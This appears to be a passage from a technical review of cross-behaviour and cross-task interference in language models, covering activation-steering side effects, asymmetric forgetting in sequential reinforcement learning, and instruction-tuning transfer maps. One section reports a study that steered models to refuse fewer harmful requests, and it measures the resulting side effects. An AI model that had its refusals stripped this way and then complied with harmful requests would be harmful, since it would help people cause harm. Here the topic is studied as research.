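If overlap between steering directions caused the side effects, behaviours with similar directions should affect each other strongly. Ong and colleagues tested this by predicting each effect from the cosine similarity of the two behaviours' directions. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a straight line to the remaining effects, and used the line to predict the effects they had left out.

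Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen2.5 7B. The best of several variants explained 22%, 23% and 19% respectively. Even these figures overstate the variants' performance, because the best one was chosen for each model after the results were known.

The opposite-signed pairs limit any symmetric measure, but they don't fully explain such a poor result. The matrix can be split into a symmetric part, which contains the average of the two effects in each pair, and a remainder. The symmetric part holds 59% to 65% of the total squared effects, although this includes the effects of behaviours on themselves. An ideal symmetric measure could therefore do much better than 23%. Cosine similarity is bad at predicting even the average of the two effects in a pair.

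This counts against the idea that overlap determines the strength of an interaction while something else determines its direction. It doesn't rule out crowding among features, though, since one steering direction may combine many of them.

Similar steering directions tend to have similar effects on other behaviours. Predicting a new direction's side effects by copying those measured for the most similar known direction gave a rank correlation of about 0.5 with the true side effects. But we can infer little from the similarity of two directions about how steering with one changes the behaviour that the other targets.

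### Forecasting effects with a propagation map

Ong and colleagues then built a forecast that isn't symmetric. For the steered behaviour i, they use its steering direction v_i. For the measured behaviour j, they use a probe r_j, a linear formula that predicts the judge's score from the activations four or five layers after the steering. A matrix W, the propagation map, connects the two by predicting the later activations from those at the steering layer. The forecast is

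M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

They fit W and the probes to 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. The forecast of how steering thoroughness affects uncertainty disclosure uses the steering direction for thoroughness and the probe for uncertainty disclosure. The reverse forecast uses the steering direction for uncertainty disclosure and the probe for thoroughness, so the two forecasts can differ in size and sign.

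The table gives the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of steering a behaviour. Each prediction uses no data from steering that behaviour. The table covers the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that have reliable probes.

| Forecast based on | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine similarity of two steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
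| Steering direction and probe | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Steering direction, propagation map and probe | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Actual change in later activations, and probe | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Actual change, and a readout fitted to measured effects | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

In the Gemma models, most of the improvement over cosine similarity comes from using a probe for the measured behaviour instead of its steering direction. The map adds another 0.05 to 0.10. When Ong and colleagues included all 67 behaviours, the forecast for Gemma 3 12B was slightly better without the map.

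The map learns which activations go together in ordinary answers rather than simulating the layers it spans, so it may not match what those layers do to an artificial push. If thorough answers usually mention uncertainty, for example, W could learn that association without representing its cause.

The last row is stronger evidence that downstream computation matters. For that row, they steered the model, recorded how the later activations changed, and fitted a new readout for each measured behaviour using the effects of the other steered behaviours. The much higher correlations show that activations a few layers later contain a lot of information about side effects that the original probes miss. Fitting a similar readout to the original steering directions would show how much of this information the intervening layers add.

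The forecast predicts fairly well whether a behaviour will increase or decrease. Among the 10% of effects it predicts to be largest, it gets the sign right 68% of the time in Gemma 3 4B, 78% in Gemma 3 12B and 71% in Qwen2.5 7B. Always choosing the more common sign would be right 50% to 58% of the time.

But raw cosine similarity gets 66%, 75% and 67% of the signs right among the effects it predicts to be largest, and the differences from the propagation map are too small to distinguish from chance. Predicting signs this well therefore doesn't require a model of downstream computation. The opposite-signed pairs would be a better test, because cosine similarity gets exactly one of the two signs right in each pair. If the propagation map often got both right, it would be capturing something about the asymmetry. Ong and colleagues don't report how often it does.

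### Some behaviours are easier to change

The size of an effect depends much more on the measured behaviour, which alone explains 34% to 49% of the variance, than on the steered behaviour, which alone explains 5% to 15%. Six of the nine strongest effects that Ong and colleagues list for Gemma 3 4B are changes in how much initiative the model takes or how often it gives examples.

This can produce asymmetries in size. If initiative changes easily and another behaviour hardly changes, the effect on initiative will usually be larger, whatever the relationship between the two. Ranking behaviours by their average sensitivity finds the largest side effects more accurately than the propagation map does.

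The sensitivity could come from the model or from the scoring. An answer can always include another example, but most prompts give the model no opportunity to ask for confirmation before deleting a file. If a behaviour rarely comes up, steering will have a small average effect on it, even if it changes the behaviour a lot when it does come up.

There is also some doubt about what the judge measures. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers they both scored). But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the ratings met the standard for agreement on only four: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners, and use of analogies. Initiative and thoroughness are not among the four, so the two models may agree about thoroughness without measuring what a person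 would mean by it.

### Side effects on safety

Most of the 67 behaviours are styles of answering, and a change of style isn't a loss of capability. A model that answers less thoroughly may still be able to supply everything it left out. Tests where one answer is clearly better make it easier to judge whether a change is harmful.

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less social bias. They used five steering methods and measured the side effects on other safety and reasoning tests. They combined these into one measure, which they call entanglement, by squaring the changes in the scores, averaging them and taking the square root. The table gives entanglement in percentage points.

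| Measured | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social behaviour, such as flattery | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Truthfulness | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger than the beneficial ones. They made up 52% of all changes but 84.3% of the squared entanglement, because squaring gives a single change of 10 points as much weight as a hundred changes of 1 point.

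Some of the imbalance may arise because a model that already does well on a test has more room to get worse than to improve, so even steering in a random direction could do more harm than good. Siu and colleagues didn't test a random direction, so we can't tell how much of the harm depends on what they steered towards.

The table also looks asymmetric. Suppressing refusal changed hallucination by 3.2 points, while reducing hallucination changed refusal by only 0.8. Steering was much more effective at suppressing refusal than at reducing hallucination or bias, and a more effective intervention may simply have larger side effects.

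Siu and colleagues propose superposition as a possible cause but don't test it. Their results also suggest that the effects depend a lot on the model. Reducing one kind of hallucination made Gemma 2 2B agree more with left-leaning opinions and Llama 3.1 8B agree more with right-leaning ones.

Reasoning scores changed by only about 1 point. But the researchers discarded any steering setting that changed the model's predictions too much on ordinary prompts, which probably protected its reasoning. Without this filter, steering refusal or hallucination often more than doubled overall entanglement.

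### When accuracy falls

Stronger steering can lower accuracy on tests of knowledge. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which moderate steering lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while strong steering made the writing worse. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods and found that side effects generally grew with steering strength. No activation-steering method made a model express a concept more clearly than a written instruction did without causing more side effects.

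In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion in three ways. Uniform steering adds the same vector at every token. The other two methods change a token's activations only if they fall on the wrong side of a boundary between, say, honest and dishonest answers. One moves them to a fixed target on the right side, and the other moves them in proportion to their distance from the boundary.

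The table gives MMLU accuracy alongside the judge's honesty and compassion scores, which come from a separate test in which the model was told to be dishonest or dismissive.

| Steering | Honesty score | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion score | MMLU with compassion steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Fixed target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
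| Proportional | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

At higher strengths, uniform steering towards compassion pushed MMLU accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that had only lost its knowledge could still guess, so the steered model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions.

At the strengths in the table, the damage seems to depend on how much steering changes the activations on unrelated text. Many neutral tokens were on the dishonest side of the boundary. The fixed-target method moved them to the honest target, and MMLU accuracy fell by 16 points. The proportional method barely moved tokens that were close to the boundary, and accuracy fell by only 3 points. Rahmanisa and colleagues similarly found a lot of harm when they forced language neurons to be active on text in other languages.

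The proportional method also had a weaker effect on honesty, so part of its advantage may come from steering less. The two methods' effects on compassion were closer in size. Uniform steering raised the compassion score by 53 points and lowered the MMLU score by about 7, while the proportional method raised compassion by 46 points and lowered MMLU by 0.1. A small difference in strength probably can't explain the whole difference in MMLU loss, but comparing the methods at equal compassion scores would show whether it does.

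## Training on mathematics, then on question answering

Developers often train a model on several skills in turn. Unlike the side effects of steering, damage from a later stage then stays in the finished model unless something repairs it. Yang, Ding and Xiong (2026), in *A Local Perturbation Theory for Cross-Domain Interference and Recovery in Multi-Domain RL*, studied a case where training on question answering (QA) undid much of what a model had just learned in mathematics, while training in the opposite order did little harm. (They aren't the group that compared 23 steering methods.)

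### Four stages of reinforcement learning

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model with 4 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of giving the model text to imitate. Their algorithm, GRPO, has the model write eight answers to each prompt and scores them. It then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In mathematics and QA, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In code, it was the fraction of tests the program passed. In creative writing, it was based on a larger language model's comparison of the answer with a reference.

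Each stage used 5,120 examples and started from the previous stage's final weights. The table gives the scores after each stage, including a short return to mathematics at the end.

| After training on | Mathematics | Code | QA | Writing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
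| QA | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Mathematics again | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

The mathematics score fell by 6.59 points during the QA stage and by another 2.24 during the writing stage. The code score fell by about 2 points after the code stage, and the QA score did not fall after the QA stage. All five mathematics tests showed a loss during the QA stage, ranging from 2.9 to 9.0 points, so the drop isn't specific to one set of questions. But each row comes from a single training run, so small differences could be chance.

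The further loss during the writing stage is less convincing, because when the model trained on writing directly after mathematics, its mathematics score rose slightly, from 66.84 to 67.16.

QA training raised the original model's mathematics score from 43.19 to 55.31. It hurt mathematics performance only when the model had already trained on mathematics.

### Reversing the order

A model trained first on QA scored 63.31 on QA, and still scored 63.00 after training on mathematics. Its mathematics score was 65.33. Training on QA lowered mathematics scores by 6.59 points, about 21 times the 0.31-point drop in QA from training on mathematics.

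That ratio exaggerates the difference, because training on QA had raised the QA score by only 2.67 points. Mathematics training erased 12% of that gain. QA training erased 28% of the model's total gain in mathematics since the start, or 96% of its gain during the mathematics stage. The proportional loss was therefore roughly two to eight times larger for mathematics, depending on which gain is used.

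The harmful stage was the shorter one. The selected checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) came after 300 steps of QA training in the first order and after 675 steps of mathematics training in the reverse order. The comparison is imperfect because only the first order began with code.

Yang and colleagues also trained Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model from another family, on mathematics and then QA. Its mathematics score rose from 40.15 to 48.14 after the mathematics training, then fell to 47.56 after QA. A short return to mathematics training raised it to 48.76. They call the drop after QA smaller but consistent. However, it was 0.58 points in one run, and the score on one of the five tests rose, so this is weak evidence that the interference generalises. They don't report results for the reverse order on this model, so the result doesn't show whether the asymmetry holds for it.

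### Other models, other victims

Other experiments found the opposite asymmetry. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model of the same size that had only been pretrained. Training on mathematics after science lowered the model's accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 38.3% to 25.4%. Training on science after mathematics barely changed its accuracy on mathematics, which went from 82.8% to 83.3%.

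GPQA questions have four options, so 25.4% is about what guessing would give. The untrained model scored about 10%, well below guessing, so much of its gain probably came from learning to give answers the scorer would accept. Mathematics training may then have partly undone this, much as fine-tuning on sentiment labels seemed to ruin translation. Qwen3-4B-Thinking could already answer such questions before it trained on QA, which might be why mathematics training hurt its QA score so little.

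The four-stage order comes from *Omni-Thinker* (2025), where Li, Zhou and colleagues chose it to limit forgetting in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on mathematics lowered that model's QA score from 41.5% to 37.9%, while training on QA barely changed its mathematics score, which went from 55.5% to 55.1%. Putting mathematics before QA makes sense for such a model because it protects QA from the mathematics training. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the same order put mathematics before the stage that lowered the model's mathematics score most.

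Apparently neither subject is inherently fragile. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which describes a much larger training programme of this kind, similarly concludes that the best order depends on the model's behaviour and how it learns. A good explanation of the asymmetry therefore has to consider the state of the particular model as well as the two tasks.

*Omni-Thinker* offers a possible explanation for why training on writing sometimes hurts mathematics. Training on mathematics and code made the model's choice of words less random on every task, while training on writing made it more random. This explanation works less well for question answering, where the reward depends on a correct answer, as in mathematics.

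### What gradients and neurons can't explain

Many methods for training on several tasks assume that interference comes from gradient conflict, where the gradients of two tasks point in opposite directions and a small step that improves one task makes the other worse. Yang and colleagues tested this by computing the cosine between the mathematics and QA gradients while they trained a model on all four domains together. The cosine stayed close to zero. It was negative in some layers and positive in others, but small in both cases.

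These gradients come from joint training, so they might have been different during the QA stage that did the damage. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested sequential training in *One Step, One Lead*. They gave Qwen3-4B one step of mathematics training and then one step of chat training, and measured how much the chat step raised the loss on new mathematics answers. Over 32 repetitions, gradient conflict had a rank correlation of −0.19 with this increase. Counting conflict separately in each type of module gave a similar correlation of −0.22, and neither is distinguishable from zero.

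The two tasks could also interfere by changing the same neurons, but the neurons that changed most overlapped little between domains. Yang and colleagues compared the 10% of neurons in each layer that changed most, and the average overlap was below 0.19 for every pair of domains. Reinforcement learning also left most weights nearly unchanged. In each of the four models trained on a single domain, 77% to 89% of the weights moved by less than 0.0000001.

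I would not rely too heavily on either number. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) points out that models are often stored in bfloat16, a low-precision number format in which a weight changes only if the update is at least about half the gap to the next representable number. Rounding hides many smaller updates, so the changes look sparser than they are. An overlap of 0.19 is low, but still well above the roughly 0.05 expected between two random tenths of a layer.

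The most active neurons overlapped much more among mathematics, code and QA, while writing overlapped somewhat less with the other three. When training on two domains changed the same neurons a lot, 97% of those neurons were also among the most active in both. QA training can therefore affect mathematics by changing a neuron that is active in both tasks, even if mathematics training never changed it. Shared activity shows only where the tasks could interact.

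Yang and colleagues then compared the directions of the changes. In neurons that code and mathematics training had both changed heavily, the two updates mostly pointed the same way, and code training had indeed helped mathematics a lot. The mathematics and QA updates conflicted in layers 3 to 6 and agreed in layers 14 to 21. Comparing directions seems like a plausible way to tell help from harm, but cosine and overlap are both symmetric, so these measures can't explain why QA hurt mathematics more than mathematics hurt QA.

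### Curvature

Their explanation uses curvature, meaning how fast a task's loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. Suppose training on task A ends at weights θ, and later training on task B changes them by δ. Then A's loss changes by

L_A(θ + δ) − L_A(θ) = g_A·δ + ½ δᵀH̄_Aδ

This comes from following A's loss along the straight line from θ to θ + δ. The slope at the start is g_A·δ, where g_A is the gradient. If the slope stayed constant, the loss would change by g_A·δ, but the slope changes along the line at a rate set by the matrix of second derivatives, H_A. The earlier the slope changes, the more of the line it affects, so H̄_A is an average of H_A that gives more weight to the start.

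When training on A has converged, the slope of A's loss is close to zero in every direction. The first term is then small, and training on B harms A mainly through the second term, which depends on how far B moves the weights and how sharply A's loss curves in that direction.

The reverse effect depends on B's curvature and A's update, so the two effects need not be equal. Suppose a model has two weights. Task A's curvature is 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and task B's is 1 along both. Both tasks start from their own minimum, so the first term is zero.

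- B's update is (0.3, 0.1). It costs A ½(100 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01), or about 4.5.
- A's update is (−0.1, 0.3). It costs B ½(0.01 + 0.09), or 0.05.

The two updates have the same length and are at right angles, so their cosine is zero. Yet B does 90 times as much damage to A as A does to B. If B's update had been (0.1, 0.3), which has the same length but lies mostly along A's flat axis, the damage to A would have been only about 0.55.

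The equation may also explain why QA training helped mathematics in the original model but hurt it after the model had trained on mathematics. Before mathematics training, the slope of the mathematics loss isn't zero, so a QA update can happen to lower that loss too. Once training has brought the loss to a minimum, no nearby change to the model can lower it further.

The idea is older than language models of this kind. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used the same expansion to argue that a network forgets less when its first task ends in a flatter minimum. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) objected that flatness explains only part of forgetting. When the first task, and therefore its curvature, was held fixed, only 12 of 30 second tasks caused forgetting. This objection applies to a single number for how flat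 a minimum is, but not to the full equation, which also accounts for the direction in which each second task moves the weights.

A more serious problem with the equation as an explanation is that it is true of any smooth loss. However QA training had changed the loss on mathematics, some combination of the slope and the average curvature would have matched the change. The testable claims are that the curvature term is the larger one and that most of the damage comes from a small set of directions that both tasks use. Yang and colleagues ran three experiments that bear on these claims.

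### Undoing part of the update

The first was a rollback that restored a few neurons in the QA-trained model to their weights from before the QA stage, with no further training. To choose the neurons, they multiplied three scores: how active each neuron was on both tasks, how much QA training had changed it, and how directly its QA update opposed its mathematics update. A larger version also restored parts of the attention heads. The last row of the table is the model before the QA stage.

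| Chosen by | Share restored | Mathematics | Drop recovered | Change in QA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 1.3% | 59.49 | −6.3% | +0.01 |
| Activity and size | 1.3% | 60.53 | 9.6% | +0.04 |
| Activity and opposition | 1.3% | 60.55 | 9.9% | −0.05 |
| Size and opposition | 1.3% | 61.11 | 18.3% | +0.04 |
| All three | 1.3% | 61.25 | 20.4% | −0.06 |
| Larger version, with attention | 9.8% | 63.68 | 57.4% | −0.13 |
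| Everything | 100% | 66.49 | 100% | −1.81 |

The larger rollback recovered 57.4% of the drop in mathematics and lost only 0.13 of the 1.81 points that the QA stage had added. I find this the most informative result in the paper, because it shows that most of the damage to mathematics came from changes that contributed little to QA. If the two tasks had been competing for the same capacity, returning it to mathematics should have lowered the QA score by roughly as much as QA had gained from it.

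Unlike the experiment on freezing shared components, this one has a random control, but only for the 1.3% rollback. We therefore don't know how much a random 9.8% rollback would have recovered. Restoring more of the old model should recover more of the old mathematics score, however the restored part is chosen.

The experiment is weaker evidence about why the chosen neurons matter. All the selections beat the random one, but the non-random selections differ from each other by at most 0.7 points of mathematics accuracy, in single runs. Choosing by activity alone recovered 16.6%, more than choosing by activity and size together, which is hard to explain unless the ranking is partly noise. Activity alone matched the full score, at 20.4%, when it used the same number of neurons per layer. So the harm seems to be concentrated, but opposition between the two updates may not be what identifies the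 neurons responsible.

### Measuring the curvature

The second experiment measured mathematics curvature along the direction of the larger rollback. Yang and colleagues moved the weights slightly forwards and backwards in that direction, computed the mathematics gradient at both points, and took the difference. They did the same for two random directions, one with the same number of units in each layer as the rollback and one with the same total number of units. The values below are in thousandths.

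| Checkpoint | Rollback direction | Random, same layers | Random, any layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before QA training | 3.23 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| QA step 150 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 7.77 |
| QA step 300 (selected) | −8.69 | 7.47 | 4.35 |
| QA step 450 | −4.28 | −1.00 | −0.73 |

Before QA training, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as sharply in the rollback direction as in the random ones, as the curvature account predicts. A smaller probe step halved the estimate, but the ratios were still about 4 and 5.

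The later rows are harder to reconcile with the equation. At the checkpoint whose mathematics score had dropped to 59.90, the curvature in the rollback direction was negative, so the loss bent downwards. But the equation uses the average curvature along the straight line between the first checkpoint and that one. Curvature was measured only at the two ends of the line, where it has opposite signs. The model at step 150 probably isn't on the line. The average gives more weight to the start, so it may well be positive, but nobody has computed it.

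It's also unclear whether the curvature is large enough. With its value from before QA training, the second term of the equation is about 0.00009 for this direction, in units of training loss. Training loss doesn't convert simply into test accuracy, so the effect on accuracy could be large or almost zero.

Lin and colleagues had less success with curvature. They used it to predict which words in a chat answer would become more likely in one training step after becoming less likely in the step before. The predictions scored 0.498, no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Predictions based on how far each word's probability had fallen scored 0.567. They measured the curvature of the chat loss, in 2.5% of the parameters, in a model that hadn't converged on either task, so the result doesn't refute an account of what happens after training on mathematics has finished. It does make me doubt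 that curvature is a practical tool for prediction.

Yang and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the shape of the QA loss, which they say is flat in the direction that mathematics training moved the weights. They measured curvature only for the mathematics loss, and inferred the flatness of the QA loss from the fact that QA survived. Applying the same probe to the QA loss along the mathematics update, when QA is trained first, would test this directly. Comparing the lengths of the two updates would show whether QA training simply moved the weights further than mathematics training did.

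### A short return to mathematics

The third experiment (last row of the first table) added 135 steps of mathematics training after all four stages. This raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04. Code and QA rose slightly, and writing fell by 0.56 points. The average over the four domains was 66.39, compared with 65.62 for a model trained on all of them together and 65.82 for a short refresh on all four.

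The curvature account predicts a quick and selective recovery, because gradient descent corrects a displacement fastest in the directions where it does the most damage. In the two-weight example, suppose the model trains on task A again after B's update, using gradient descent with a step size of 0.005. Each step halves the displacement along A's steep axis but shrinks it by only 0.5% along the flat one. After five steps, A's loss has fallen from 4.5 to about 0.009. If the model had reached B's minimum before returning to A, these steps raise B's loss by only about 0.04.

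Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this, provided that the average curvature is positive throughout the shared directions, movement in other directions has little effect on them, and the model stays close to where mathematics training ended. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent on a fixed loss. Their training used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and in reinforcement learning the loss shifts as the model's answers change. They don't estimate most of the constants, so the theorem is better read as a description of how recovery could work than as a prediction of 135 steps.

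The original mathematics stage took 180 steps to raise the score by 6.86 points, and the return to mathematics took 135 steps to raise it by 8.38. Relearning was faster, but not by enough to show that the skill had stayed intact. Both step counts mark the best validation score, and most of the recovery came early. The Phi model needed only 45 steps to relearn, compared with 1,065 the first time, but it had lost almost nothing.

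### Lost capacity or disturbed access

The return to mathematics is much better evidence about capacity. The final model is within 1.7 points of the best single-domain model in every domain, so one set of 4 billion weights can hold nearly everything that the four stages taught. The model trained in the reverse order also had room for both tasks, scoring 65.33 on mathematics and 63.00 on QA. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't explain why the mathematics score fell to 59.90.

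Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show what a real shortage of capacity looks like in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained small models on Spanish while penalising changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated earlier. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had almost no spare capacity, and it traded one language off against the other however strong the penalty was. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by contrast, mathematics performance recovered and QA performance did not change.

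*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) also found little sign of a forced trade-off when a model trained on several domains at once. Compared with training on mathematics alone, mixed training improved performance on 16 of 30 competition problems and worsened it on 11. A small shortage may still explain the last point or so separating the combined models from the specialists, but single runs aren't enough to tell.

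With a shortage of room ruled out, two explanations remain. QA training may have overwritten part of the mathematical skill, which the model then relearned, or it may have left the skill in place and disturbed the model's access to it. Neither repair shows which happened, because the rollback restores the old weights along with anything that was lost, and the short return provides new mathematics training.

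Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a way to distinguish misaligned readout from real forgetting of facts. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies, then on biographies of new people. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly returned as training on the new biographies continued. The old facts never reappeared in the training data, so the model must have kept them through the collapse. The new training had shifted all the old representations in the same direction, causing misaligned readout, and removing this shift eliminated the collapse. Afterwards, real forgetting occurred as the individual facts slowly eroded.

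Palit and colleagues' test would also apply here, although recalling a birthplace is very different from solving olympiad problems and they didn't use reinforcement learning. One could look for a common shift in the model's activations on mathematics problems before and after the QA stage, subtract it, and measure mathematics again without restoring any weights or training on any mathematics. If the score recovered, the model had kept the skill through the QA stage.

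## Instruction-tuning mixtures from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

QA training made a model worse at mathematics even though the model had the capacity for both, but most of that evidence comes from one model. Comparing models of different sizes is a more general test, because interference caused by limited capacity should shrink as models grow. Siboni and Rostami trained models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the same task mixtures and found no sign that interference shrank with size.

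### Eight tasks from one set of papers

When each task has its own dataset, it's hard to tell whether an effect comes from the task or from its subject matter. Siboni and Rostami avoided much of this problem by generating all their tasks from 110 papers on motor control and its disorders. GPT-5-mini turned passages from the papers into eight types of exercise: cloze (filling in a missing phrase), multiple choice with one correct option, multiple choice with several, matching terms with definitions, writing definitions, explaining causes, multi-hop questions, and critiques of a study's methods. The training examples came from the 88 oldest papers, and the 14,618 test questions came from the 22 newest.

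The experiments used instruction tuning, which trains a model on instructions paired with suitable responses. Each run used 6,000 examples, divided equally among the task types in the mixture (the sources). The mixture never included the task type being tested (the target), so the target's score shows what the model learned from the other tasks. The 751 runs covered five Qwen3 models and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Before training, the two largest models scored below 22% on causal explanations, multi-hop questions and critiques, but about 79% on multiple-choice questions with one correct option.

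### The transfer map

For each target T, they fitted a simple additive model:

y_T(M) = μ_T + Σ_S β_{S→T} z_S + ε

Here y_T(M) is the accuracy on T after training on mixture M, μ_T is a constant, ε is the error, and z_S is 1 if the mixture includes source S and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β_{S→T} estimates how much adding S to a mixture changes accuracy on T when the total stays at 6,000 examples. The additive model assumes that a source has the same effect whatever else is in the mixture. This isn't quite true, but the model explained 77% of the variance between mixtures for the same target in Qwen3-32B, and 75% in the Mistral model. It also predicted the results of new mixtures with an average error of 2.3 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for a prediction of no change.

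Siboni and Rostami then subtract the average coefficient of the target's seven sources from each source's coefficient. The result is the change in accuracy when that source replaces an average source. The transfer map is the table of these values for every source and target. The table below gives the values for multi-hop questions in Qwen3-32B, in percentage points. Its last column gives the coefficients before subtracting the average, which was −0.17.

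| Source | Replacing an average source | Joining a mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions | +5.27 | +5.10 |
| Causal explanations | +2.55 | +2.38 |
| Cloze | +1.27 | +1.10 |
| Matching | +0.75 | +0.58 |
| Multiple choice, one answer | −0.03 | −0.20 |
| Multiple choice, several answers | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Critiques | −9.72 | −9.89 |

The two columns are almost the same here but can differ a lot for other targets. An average source raised accuracy on causal explanations by 2.40 points. Critiques have a value of −2.37 for that target, so adding them to a mixture had almost no effect. A negative entry in the map can mean that a source helps less than most.

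The map also can't show whether every added source does a small amount of harm. Suppose each source would help by 3 points but crowding takes away 1 point whenever a source joins the mixture. The accuracies would be the same if there were no crowding and each source helped by 2 points. Siboni and Rostami prove that no data from this design can separate the two cases. The data can still show that one source does more harm than another.

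### Effects in opposite directions

If the effects between any two tasks were equal in both directions, the map would correlate perfectly with its transpose, the same table with sources and targets swapped. The correlation was 0.30 for Qwen3-32B and 0.29 for the Mistral model. Noise would also lower this correlation, so Siboni and Rostami tested each of the 28 pairs of tasks separately. The two directions differed significantly in 14 pairs for Qwen3-32B and 13 for the Mistral model, compared with the one or two expected by chance for each model. In three pairs for Qwen3-32B and four for the Mistral model, the two effects had opposite signs and each was clearly different from zero.

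These are the five most asymmetric pairs in Qwen3-32B. The last two columns, calculated from the averages, give the effects of joining a mixture.

| A and B | A on B, relative | B on A, relative | A on B, joining | B on A, joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-hop, causal | +10.71 | +2.55 | +13.11 | +2.38 |
| Definitions, multi-hop | +5.27 | −1.24 | +5.10 | −1.92 |
| Critiques, multi-hop | −9.72 | −3.85 | −9.89 | −3.45 |
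| Critiques, causal | −2.37 | +3.11 | +0.03 | +3.51 |
| Definitions, causal | +2.49 | −2.25 | +4.89 | −2.93 |

Siboni and Rostami highlight a gain of 5.3 points in one direction between definitions and multi-hop questions, and a loss of 1.9 points in the other. Only the gain is measured relative to an average source, but the two effects have opposite signs on either scale. The effects between definitions and causal explanations also have opposite signs on both scales. Those between critiques and causal explanations have opposite signs only on the relative scale, so this pair isn't an example of one task helping another that harms it.

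Some of the differences in effect size probably reflect how easily each score changes. Relative to an average source, no source changed accuracy on cloze, matching or single-answer multiple choice by more than 0.6 points, while scores on causal explanations changed by up to 10.7 points. Matching scores were already close to the maximum.

### Interference in larger models

Siboni and Rostami fitted the map again for Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 24 runs for each. The correlations with the 32B map ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, although the 32B model has 53 times as many parameters as the smallest.

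Correlation alone is a poor test of capacity, though, because the two maps would still correlate perfectly if every effect were half as large in the 32B model as in the 0.6B model. The sizes of the effects are better evidence. Relative to an average source, critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9.3 to 11.6 points at all five model sizes, and definitions raised it by 4.4 to 5.8 points.

A second experiment had a similar result. Siboni and Rostami used the 32B map to choose a mixture for each target, then compared it with training on all seven sources at every model size. The multi-hop mixture leaves out critiques and both kinds of multiple choice. The critique mixture leaves out multi-hop questions, cloze and multiple choice with several answers. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, from leaving these sources out.

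| Model | Correlation with 32B map | Gain in multi-hop | Gain in critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.78 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.88 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.92 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | – | 11.9 | 8.0 |

The largest model gained the most from dropping the harmful sources, the opposite of what we would expect if limited capacity caused the interference. The estimates are too uncertain to show a trend (the 95% interval for multi-hop at 8B runs from 2.2 to 10.5), but there is no sign that interference shrinks as models grow. Measuring in percentage points could hide some decline, because a ten-point loss is a larger share of a lower starting score.

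The harm here is also a failure to improve rather than the loss of an existing skill. The untrained 32B model got 20% of the multi-hop questions right. Training on all seven sources raised this only to 22%, while the chosen mixture raised it to 34%.

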